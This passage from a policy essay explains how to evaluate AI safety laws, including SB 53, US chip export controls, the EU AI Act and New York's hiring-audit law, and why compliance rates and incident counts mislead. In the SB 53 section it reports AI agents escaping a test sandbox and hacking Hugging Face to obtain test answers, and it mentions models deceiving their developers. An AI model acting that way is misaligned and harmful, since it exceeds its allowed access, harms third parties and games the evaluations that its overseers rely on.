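Before counting disclosures under the whistleblower duty, an evaluator should establish who can use it. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who notices something alarming but has no such responsibility has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on recent amendments, which had gone into print late the week before. An evaluator should work from the enacted text, because a press release or early summary may describe protections that the final law lacks. If few employees qualify, a low number of disclosures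 is weak evidence of how many dangers the staff saw.

SB 53 also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for safe and equitable AI research, but those provisions operate only if the state funds them. They have a different aim from the rest of the law and work through a different causal chain, so an evaluator should judge them separately.

### What officials learned and used

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned,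 set out this "trust but verify" approach before the law passed. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described the law's duties as "evidence-generating transparency measures".

On this reading, the law should be judged first by what officials learned through it and what they did with the information. An evaluator could log every item that reaches the state through SB 53, recording what officials knew beforehand, who read the item, and which decisions it changed. A report that repeats a company's blog post would give officials no new information. A confidential summary that led officials to demand a better shutdown plan would count for a lot, even if nobody was ever hurt.

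California's experience in 2026 shows why the log has to record where each item came from. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attackers were agents built on two of its models. The agents had escaped an isolated computing environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State officials said SB 53 did not apply to this hack.

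In September, Governor Newsom cited AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to the Governor of California, the recommendations that followed in November would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, and give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped testing environments as a reason for urgency.

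Officials learned a great deal and used it, but the best-known evidence came from a victim's disclosure and a developer's voluntary account, so SB 53 does not deserve all the credit. It may still deserve some, because the agency that drafted the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries. Outsiders cannot see whether those summaries shaped the advice.

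### Is that too easy a test?

A sceptic will object that a law can pass this test without making people safer. Officials almost always learn something from mandatory reports, and any later policy will cite some of what they learn. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. If those fail, even the information may be poor. Arnold and Llerena favour stronger reporting but write that "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." If reports go to an agency with little authority, the public pays for the reporting and gets almost none of the benefit.

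Evaluators should ask about safety at some point, because legislators named catastrophic risk as the problem they aimed to address. There is still a reasonable case for starting with transparency. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers were right to do so because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Defenders of the law can also argue that it would be unfair to expect a transparency law to prevent catastrophes by itself.

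The solution is to state both the near-term target and the final aim, with a date for each. For SB 53, these might be written as follows.

- By January 2028, officials have received information through SB 53 that they did not already have, and can name at least one decision that it changed.
- By January 2032, serious incidents involving frontier models are rarer than they would have been without SB 53 and the rules that grew out of it.

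The dates are a matter of judgement, but the earlier one should come soon, because evidence about a model that its developer has already replaced twice may be of little use.

Stating both also helps officials decide what to fix. If they have learned nothing by 2028, the information is not reaching them, and they could widen the reporting duties or hire people who can read the reports. If they have learned plenty but incidents are still as common in 2032, more disclosure probably won't help, and legislators should consider binding duties on how companies build and test models. An evaluator who looked only at incidents could not tell these two situations apart.

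New state standards would complicate the second statement. If California makes independent testing mandatory and incidents then fall, SB 53 should get part of the credit only if the evidence it produced helped bring about the standards. The log could also be used to check whether it did.

### A contested aim: US controls on AI chips

SB 53's aims are written in one place. American controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China are a harder case because officials have given several reasons for them, and the same fact can be evidence that the controls are achieving one aim and failing at another.

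The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the central rules in October 2022. It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. The main stated aim was therefore to deny military use. The rules restricted chips above certain performance levels, supercomputers, and the equipment for making advanced chips, so limiting China's computing power was both the means and an aim in its own right. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had given a third aim in a speech, saying that the United States should no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and should keep the largest lead it could. Washington has revised the rules several times since.

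*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. People often cite this gap, and many readers will conclude from it that the controls have failed.

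The 93 days are weak evidence either way about military use. They show that any army can download a strong model, which matters if the aim was to keep good AI away from China's armed forces. But they do not show whether restricted chips have reached military laboratories, or whether those laboratories can run the weapons simulations that worried officials in 2022. To find out, an evaluator would need procurement records, evidence from smuggling cases and estimates of the computing power at military sites.

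Export controls meant to limit China's computing power can succeed even if the gap between Chinese and American models is small. The site Interconnects judged that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". If that is right, the controls may well have kept chips scarce while the company made up the difference with better data and algorithms. But "resources" could also mean money, so the remark does not show that the controls caused the shortage. Chips and chip-hours are a more direct measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) cites a report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek put the full training of its V3 model at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. A cluster of 2,000 chips could supply that in about 58 days. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to fit within the 2022 limits.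 Unlike a benchmark score, such a figure gives some indication of how much computing power a Chinese developer had and how efficiently it used it.

The gap bears most directly on the lead, where the result looks small, though its size depends on the test. An earlier forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, which may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of three months on its own index. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that ranged from three to eight months.

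The choice of which models to compare matters even more. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models. An evaluator who compared only open-weight models would therefore find China ahead by 84 days, while one who compared Kimi with the closed models would find the United States ahead by 93. Neither comparison includes unreleased models.

A lead measured in days can also shrink while the gap in scores stays the same. If the best closed model gains two points a month on some index, a rival six points behind is three months behind. If progress then speeds up to three points a month, the same six-point gap equals two months.

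Above all, the 93-day gap doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. If Chinese models would have drawn level, the controls account for the whole three-month lead, but if the gap would have been three months anyway, they had no effect on this measure. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead sets no target number, so two evaluators who agree on every fact could still disagree on whether the controls succeeded. They should say in advance which aim they are testing and how large a lead would count as success.

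### When the statute settles the argument

The text of a law can settle some disputes about its aims. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists supporting innovation among the Act's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. People often describe innovation as something the Act sacrifices. Article 1 of the GDPR, by contrast, pairs the protection of personal data with its free movement and does not mention innovation. The number of firms entering the market, which the Commission must cover in its 2028 report, is therefore a fair measure for one of the AI Act's aims. It should also be counted when assessing the Act's costs, since firms that leave because of compliance bills bear a loss.

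The number of products can fall without the rule failing in its innovation aim. If a company withdraws a hiring tool because it cannot show that the tool treats women fairly, the market has one fewer product and job applicants are better protected. The evaluator should record both the withdrawal and the reason for it.

Evidence on the Act's effect on innovation is still thin. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups in 15 sessions in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. There was broad support for the Act's objectives. Some participants welcomed one European standard in place of separate national ones, or saw compliance as a competitive advantage. But the themes also included longer development times, sceptical investors, a heavier burden on small firms, a tendency to avoid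 high-risk products altogether, and "calculated non-compliance".

These are expectations from interviews held more than two years before most of the high-risk duties will apply. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of views, so the results cannot show how common any view is. The foundation that commissioned the study thanked the German AI Association, an industry body, for opening its networks, which may have tilted the sample towards firms with complaints. The worries could still be right, and a firm that expects a burden can cancel a product years before the law applies, which would be a real effect. But the study does not count how many products the Act has stopped or helped.

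The evaluator can turn the themes into measures before December 2027, when the Annex III duties start. For example, they could count launches of AI tools for hiring and credit scoring in the EU and in comparable countries, and record how many months each took from prototype to sale. Counts started after that date would miss firms that had already given up.

The Act does not specify how much lost innovation a given gain in protection would justify. If an evaluator finds 10 per cent fewer new products and 10 per cent fewer discriminatory rejections, the two figures do not cancel out. The evaluator should report both and leave elected politicians to weigh them.

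### The tempting measure for each type of rule

Most AI safety rules use a few familiar tools, each with a number that is easy to collect but also to misread.

| Type of rule | Target outcome | Tempting wrong measure | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People outside the company learn something true and act on it | Number or length of published documents | A long document can contain nothing new |
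| Incident reporting | Authorities hear of dangers in time to respond | Rise or fall in reports | More reports can mean more honesty |
| Testing before release | Developers fix or hold back dangerous models | Share of models that pass | An easy test passes everything |
| Bans | The practice stops | Number of fines | Fines are zero if everyone obeys, and also if nobody checks |
| Computing thresholds | Duties reach the models that pose the risk and spare the rest | Number of models above the line | It rises as computing gets cheaper and ignores dangerous models below the line |

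Computing thresholds are the least obvious case because they don't protect anyone directly. A threshold determines which models are subject to duties, so an evaluator should judge it by the models it misclassifies. SB 53's findings mention both kinds of error. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. Suppose 20 models are involved in serious incidents over five years and 15 of them were above the threshold. The threshold missed a quarter of those models. If another 200 models above the threshold never showed a dangerous ability, their developers carried the duties for little apparent benefit, although some of those models may have stayed safe because of the duties.

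Rules that require testing need a similar check on what happened after a failure. If every model passes, the evaluator should ask whether developers fixed problems before the official test, which would be a success, or whether the test was too weak to find any. The final pass rate can't distinguish these cases, but records of earlier versions can help.

### Scores for laws on paper

Researchers often score the text of a law before any outcome data exist. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, such as safety, accountability and data stewardship, on a four-level scale, and found only partial or vague alignment. The principles come from a separate framework for governing AI, so the law may score low on something California's legislators never tried to do, though a low score can still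 be a sound criticism of their ambition.

Prabhakar and colleagues score eight governments' AI policies. They look at each government's whole set of laws, strategies and guidance, because comparing only the best-known law can hide gaps elsewhere. They tie each score to the provision that supports it, so readers can check it. They state that the framework "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes".

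Readers and journalists may forget that limit when they see a ranking. Two countries could pass identical laws and get the same score, even if one employs 50 inspectors and the other has none. A text score is most useful for the second of the five tasks, because it can reveal a missing step in how a law is meant to work. If a law requires developers to report incidents but gives no agency the power to investigate them, an evaluator can see before the first report arrives that the reports probably won't lead to investigations.

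## Reading compliance rates and incident counts

Once a rule is in force, the two numbers people quote most are the share of firms that comply and the number of incidents that firms report. Both depend on choices that firms make and the evaluator cannot see. A firm decides whether the rule covers it and whether something that went wrong counts as an incident. New York City's law on hiring software shows how much the first choice can hide.

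### Who complied with New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or pick staff for promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify applicants that a tool will assess them.

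The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

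*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search like applicants and assigned them 391 employers, drawn largely from firms that had recruited Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students had flagged and rejected more than two-thirds of the supposed audits, many of which were privacy notices, diversity statements or other disclosures.

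About 5 per cent of the employers had posted audit reports (18 in all), and about 3 per cent had posted notices (13 in all). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Some of the roughly 95 per cent of employers that seemed to be breaking the law may not have been, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers buy identical software, only one may need an audit, because its recruiters give the score more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

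The compliance rate therefore can't be calculated, because the number of employers the law covered is unknown. Among employers hiring in New York, compliance was 100 per cent if the law covered only the 14 that posted audits, 28 per cent if it covered 50, and 5 per cent if it covered all 267.

Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a firm is breaking a rule or is not covered by it. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping a completed audit private. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. Some of these would be violations and others would not.

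Even the audits that the students found don't give an exact count of the employers the law covers, because some firms comply when they don't have to. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The researchers also asked employers directly, through emails from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. These answers are useful, but employers with something to hide had good reason not to reply.

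### Why the published audits looked so good

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The low number more likely reflects employers keeping poor results private than hiring software in New York being mostly fair.

An employer that withholds an audit risks a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, which could cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer in New York took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though nobody outside the company knows why.

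Selective publishing can make published audits look much better than audits overall. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results while 40 get poor ones. If 20 employers with good results publish them but only two with poor results do, 91 per cent of published audits will be good, compared with 60 per cent of all audits.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits posted by November 2024 and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs from the finding that nearly all results were good mainly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. Each audit contains many ratios, covering each sex, each racial group and combinations of the two. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If nine low ratios were scattered at random among those reports, about half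 of the reports would contain at least one. A journalist could therefore accurately describe the same documents by writing that 98 per cent of results passed or that half of the audits showed possible bias.

Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In a hypothetical case, a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 applicants who said they were women, so the ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the rate for women would be 45 in 150 and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and the tool advanced every one, the ratio would be 1.27.

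Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. About 16 per cent of the reports had a more basic flaw, which was that they used test data instead of real applicants' records. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

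### Whether discrimination fell

None of this shows whether the law reduced discrimination. To judge that, an evaluator would need to know how fairly employers hired before July 2023, and the audits started only when the law did. The audits are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024, although the law requires an audit every year. The employers behind the other 12 may have broken the law or may have stopped using the tool, which is another case of null compliance. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old report could no longer compare the two.

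An audit also covers only the tool, not the whole hiring process, which matters if the law leads employers to give up their tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had done so, even though the city had not brought any enforcement actions. Recruiters then have to screen the applications themselves, and they may be more biased than the tool was. If the tool had an impact ratio of 0.85 for women and the recruiters have one of 0.7, the law has eliminated algorithmic bias at that company but made hiring less fair. The law does not require employers to publish ratios for human recruiters, so this change could go unnoticed.

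Wright and colleagues think the law should ultimately be judged by whether discrimination falls where employers use these tools. They also think the law's design prevents anyone from finding out whether it has. They still see some value in the law because it forces employers to ask what their software does and whether they need it. This benefit is plausible, but counting published audits would not measure it, so an evaluator would have to ask employers.

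### What inspectors found

Official enforcement figures were also a poor guide to compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

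The department relied on complaints to find cases. The Comptroller's staff also tested this system by calling the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. If applicants' calls were lost at the same rate, only 10 of every 40 complaints would have reached it. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

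The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a more aggressive agency with a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. If the department finds 30 violations in 2027, the increase will partly reflect the extra inspectors, so it would not by itself show that employers are complying less.

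The remedy is to measure the denominator. Inspectors could draw 100 employers at random, require each to explain what software it uses and how, and apply the same definition to all of them. If 40 employers were covered and 12 of those had a valid audit, the compliance rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44 per cent. City legislators might have to give the department clearer powers to demand this information. They could also reduce the problem, as Wright and colleagues suggest, by defining covered tools by what they do, not by how much weight employers claim to give them. Both research teams want a public repository of audits, which would make the searches unnecessary but would not reveal employers that wrongly stayed out of it.

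### Counting mentions of the EU's AI Act

A looser way to gauge compliance is to count how often people mention a law. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) did this for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They collected public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They then searched the repositories' cards, where developers describe their uploads.

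Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 mentioned the AI Act, or roughly one in 3,000. Two people read and classified each one. In 81 per cent, the mention was a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said their model complied, and others passed the responsibility to its users. The researchers concluded that the statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone complied.

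These numbers count model cards that mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues rightly caution that few mentions do not prove a lack of compliance. The developers of many of the 4.2 million repositories probably have no duties under the Act, so the denominator is far too large. Providers of free, open-source general-purpose models generally need to supply only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A developer can publish both without naming the Act, or claim to comply and publish neither. If Hugging Face added one sentence about the Act to every card, the share would rise to 100 per cent without any developer doing anything differently.

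Counting accusations is just as unreliable. The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged a violation, but one person started 10 of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases.

A better check would be to draw a random sample of models clearly covered by the Act and look for the copyright policy and the training summary. That would still measure an output, but at least one the law requires.

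### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

Incident counts have the same weakness as compliance rates, because they combine what happened with what firms disclosed. A simple identity separates the two:

reports = incidents × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that someone reports. The table shows what can happen when a new rule both improves safety and forces firms to be more open.

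| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Incidents fell by a fifth, but public reports doubled from 20 to 40 because the regulator heard about a much larger share of them. An evaluator who sees only the report counts cannot work out the rest of the table. If the reporting rate had risen only to 25 per cent, 40 reports would mean 160 incidents, and the rule would have coincided with a large increase in harm. When reports double, incidents have fallen only if the reporting rate has more than doubled.

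The reporting rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so occasionally a rise in reports is too large to be explained by better reporting alone. If reports double and there is good evidence that firms were already reporting 60 per cent of incidents, the reporting rate can have risen by two-thirds at most, so incidents must have risen by at least a fifth.

It also matters whether the duty to report has changed. If breach reports to a privacy regulator quadruple within a few weeks while the legal definition, deadline and penalties stay the same, a rise in attacks is a better explanation than firms suddenly becoming more willing to report. The evaluator should still check whether firms had just installed better detection software or were looking harder after a well-publicised attack.

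Detection affects the reporting rate because a firm has to notice an incident, decide that it meets the legal definition, and then file the report. If firms notice half of their incidents, judge that 80 per cent of those qualify, and file reports on half of the ones that qualify, the reporting rate is 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). If they then improve their monitoring and notice 90 per cent of incidents, reports rise by 80 per cent with no change in safety or honesty. A regulator that punished a firm for such an increase would discourage other firms from looking for incidents.

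Firms decide whether an incident meets the definition, which gives them the same kind of discretion that New York's employers have. A firm that files no reports may have had no incidents, may have missed them, or may have decided that none of them qualified.

### Breach notification laws

American data breach laws offer the longest experience with this problem. California passed the first, which required organisations to tell people when someone had obtained their personal information without permission, and 45 states had such laws by the end of 2009. Legislators mainly wanted to reduce identity theft. People who received a letter could freeze their credit or close an account, and firms might improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending one.

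The 6.1 per cent fall in identity theft mentioned earlier comes from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011). The count of breaches went up, but a disclosure law raises that count by itself, so the researchers rejected it as a measure from the start. They measured the harm that the laws were meant to reduce, using identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

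Complaints were a much better measure, but they too depend on reporting, and many victims never complain to anyone. Romanosky and colleagues argue that this matters little as long as the share who complain changes in the same way in every state, which they think likely because the FTC collects complaints identically across the country. They note that the totals also include thefts unrelated to any firm, such as those from stolen post. In one telephone survey, 12 per cent of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a firm and 56 per cent did not know the cause. The unrelated thefts make the estimate less precise, but they do not make it too high or too low unless they change along with the laws.

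The assumption about complaints is weaker if the law prompts people to complain. A letter about a breach may lead someone to check their bank statements, find fraud and tell the FTC. If thefts fell by 6 per cent while the share of victims who complained rose from 30 to 32 per cent, the number of complaints would hardly change. The true benefit could therefore be larger than the estimate.

The same possibility complicates the findings of a more detailed study, Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024), which used FTC data going back to 2000 and separated the laws by what they required. A basic duty to notify consumers had a small effect. Laws that also made firms notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Laws that required firms to notify consumers even when the firms judged the risk to be low appeared to increase reports by about 5 per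 cent.

Kesari considers those broader laws counterproductive, and people who receive too many letters may plausibly stop reading them. But the increase was in reports of theft, and extra letters could have led more victims to come forward even if thefts did not rise. Bank data on fraudulent accounts would help distinguish the two explanations, because banks record many losses whether or not the customer complains to the government.

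Other researchers are less sure that the laws work at all. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes their effectiveness as far from settled, more than twenty years after California passed the first one. Disputes over AI safety rules will probably last as long if evaluators start with similar data.

### Crashes and disengagements

A regulator can change an incident count by changing which incidents firms must report, even when firms report honestly. In 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and crashes involving driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. In June 2025 it narrowed the order. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only qualifying feature was that a vehicle needed towing, and they could leave out minor automated-driving crashes with less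 than about $1,000 of property damage.

Suppose a carmaker reported 100 driver-assistance crashes in the year before towing stopped being a reason to report, and 30 of them were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. If exactly the same crashes happened the following year, the carmaker would report 70. Comparing the two totals would wrongly suggest that safety had improved by 30 per cent.

An evaluator can correct that series by removing the 30 tow-only crashes from the earlier year, if the old reports record why each crash qualified. Correcting for a widened definition is much harder, because nobody collected reports on events that did not yet count. Officials who expect to revise a definition should therefore start with a broad one and record enough detail to narrow it later.

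Crash totals from different companies are also hard to compare. Some vehicles transmit data to the manufacturer after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so the company with the best information about its own crashes can look the most dangerous. NHTSA has warned users of the data about this difference in information, and about the lack of adjustment for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they travel.

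California's Department of Motor Vehicles long required companies testing self-driving cars to file an annual count of disengagements, when the system gives up control or the safety driver takes over. Journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies. But companies used their own judgement about which takeovers to count, and they chose where to drive. A mediocre system might go 20,000 miles between disengagements on quiet suburban roads, while a better one might go only 2,000 in central San Francisco.

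The ranking could also make testing less safe. A company can improve its score by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, and early intervention often prevents a crash. Disengagements can be useful to a company's own engineers, who know the circumstances of each one, but problems arise when outsiders treat the total as a safety score.

### Getting closer to the number of incidents

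Evaluators have four ways to reduce these problems, and each has a cost.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of changes in reporting by counting only incidents that are too severe to hide. A death or hospital admission leaves records with doctors, insurers and often the police, so the reporting rate starts high and has little room to rise. If it goes from 90 to 95 per cent, reports increase by only about 6 per cent for the same number of incidents. But severe incidents are rare, so there are few to count.

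They can also look for data that the regulated firms do not control, as Romanosky and colleagues did. Such data can measure harm directly and can also be used to estimate the reporting rate. Suppose a regulator holds 40 reports from companies, and a researcher uses court filings, news stories and victims' statements to compile a separate list of 30 incidents that meet the same definition. If 12 of those 30 are also in the regulator's files, the regulator appears to hear of about 40 per cent of incidents, so its 40 reports imply a total of about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and seeing what share of a second catch is tagged.

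The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is rarely quite true, because a spectacular failure will reach both the newspapers and the regulator. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low, so an evaluator should usually treat the result as a minimum.

Random audits avoid this problem because the auditor chooses where to look. An inspector could pick several developers and weeks at random, read the internal logs, and list every event the developers should have reported. If the inspector finds ten events and the developers had reported four of them, the reporting rate for that sample is 40 per cent. Repeating the audit each year would show whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or more openness. Audits are expensive and need inspectors who can understand the logs, but even a small sample would be more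 informative than another year of totals.

The simplest remedy is to keep the definition constant. If legislators have to change it, the regulator can count under both the old and new definitions for at least a year so that evaluators can link the two series.

### California's first incident summary

These remedies will face an important test after 1 January 2027, when SB 53 starts requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. Many people will want to use the first total to judge the law, though its early aim was to inform officials.

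| What the first summary shows | Tempting conclusion | What an evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | Frontier models are safe | How hard developers looked, and which events they decided did not qualify |
| Five incidents, all of models deceiving developers | Models are becoming more deceptive | Which developers test for deception, since the others are unlikely to find it |
| Thirty incidents | The law has failed | How many separate events lie behind the reports, and how many officials would have heard of without the law |

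The first year's incident count cannot show a rise or a fall because there is no earlier count to compare it with. The second year's count may well be higher simply because developers and staff have learned what to report.

The total will also depend on which reports the office reviews and when, because the summary covers incidents reviewed since the previous one. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If 20 reports arrive in December and officials read them in January, they will count toward the next year's total. The office should therefore give the numbers received and reviewed, and separate developers' reports from the public's. It can also leave out information that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it would help to know how many incidents this affected.

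SB 53's definition of an incident covers injuries and deaths as well as cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe. Deaths are hard to conceal, but a deception may be visible only to the company that ran the test, and only if the test was good enough to catch it. A combined count would mix a category with a high reporting rate and one whose rate is unknown, so the summary should list them separately. However, there are so few frontier developers that a detailed breakdown might identify a company even without its name. The office could avoid this by giving independent researchers confidential access to the details.

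SB 53 requires the incident reporting form to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the form is not required to collect that date. Unless the office adds it, an evaluator will not be able to tell whether a developer reported late or took months to notice the incident.

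Some reports may never reach California. The office can designate a federal law or standard as equivalent to the state's reporting rules, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to the state. If several developers did this, the total would fall without any change in safety, so the summary should include the number that have done so.

The office is also the only body that can easily estimate the reporting rate. Outsiders could compile a list of incidents from news reports and victims' disclosures, but they could not match it to anonymous totals. The office has the names, so it could match them privately and publish the share of outside incidents it already knew about. It would first have to remove events outside the legal definition. For instance, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face belongs on a general list of AI incidents, but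 officials said SB 53 did not apply to it, so its absence from the files would not show that a developer had failed to report.

California may soon widen the definition, since the governor asked for recommendations on expanded incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that how officials sort this information is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. A wider definition could well be the right decision, but the office could also publish a total under the 2025 definition so that readers can compare the 2028 summary with the first.

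## Choosing measures for harms that are rare or slow to appear

Even if California's yearly summary counted every critical safety incident exactly once, an evaluator could learn almost nothing from the count about whether SB 53 prevents catastrophes. Catastrophes on the scale that the law addresses should be very rare. If none happened in the five years before the law or the five years after, the law could have halved the risk, left it unchanged, or increased it.

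The presence or absence of a catastrophe in a law's first few years is weak evidence of whether the law works. Suppose catastrophes would happen once every ten years on average without the law, and the law cuts that to once every twenty. There is still a 22 per cent chance of at least one in the law's first five years, and critics would cite it as proof that the law had failed. If the law had no effect, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no catastrophe in those five years, and its sponsors would take credit for that.

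### How little a clean record shows

If catastrophes strike independently of one another at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an evaluator sets that chance to 5 per cent and solves for r:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln(20) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

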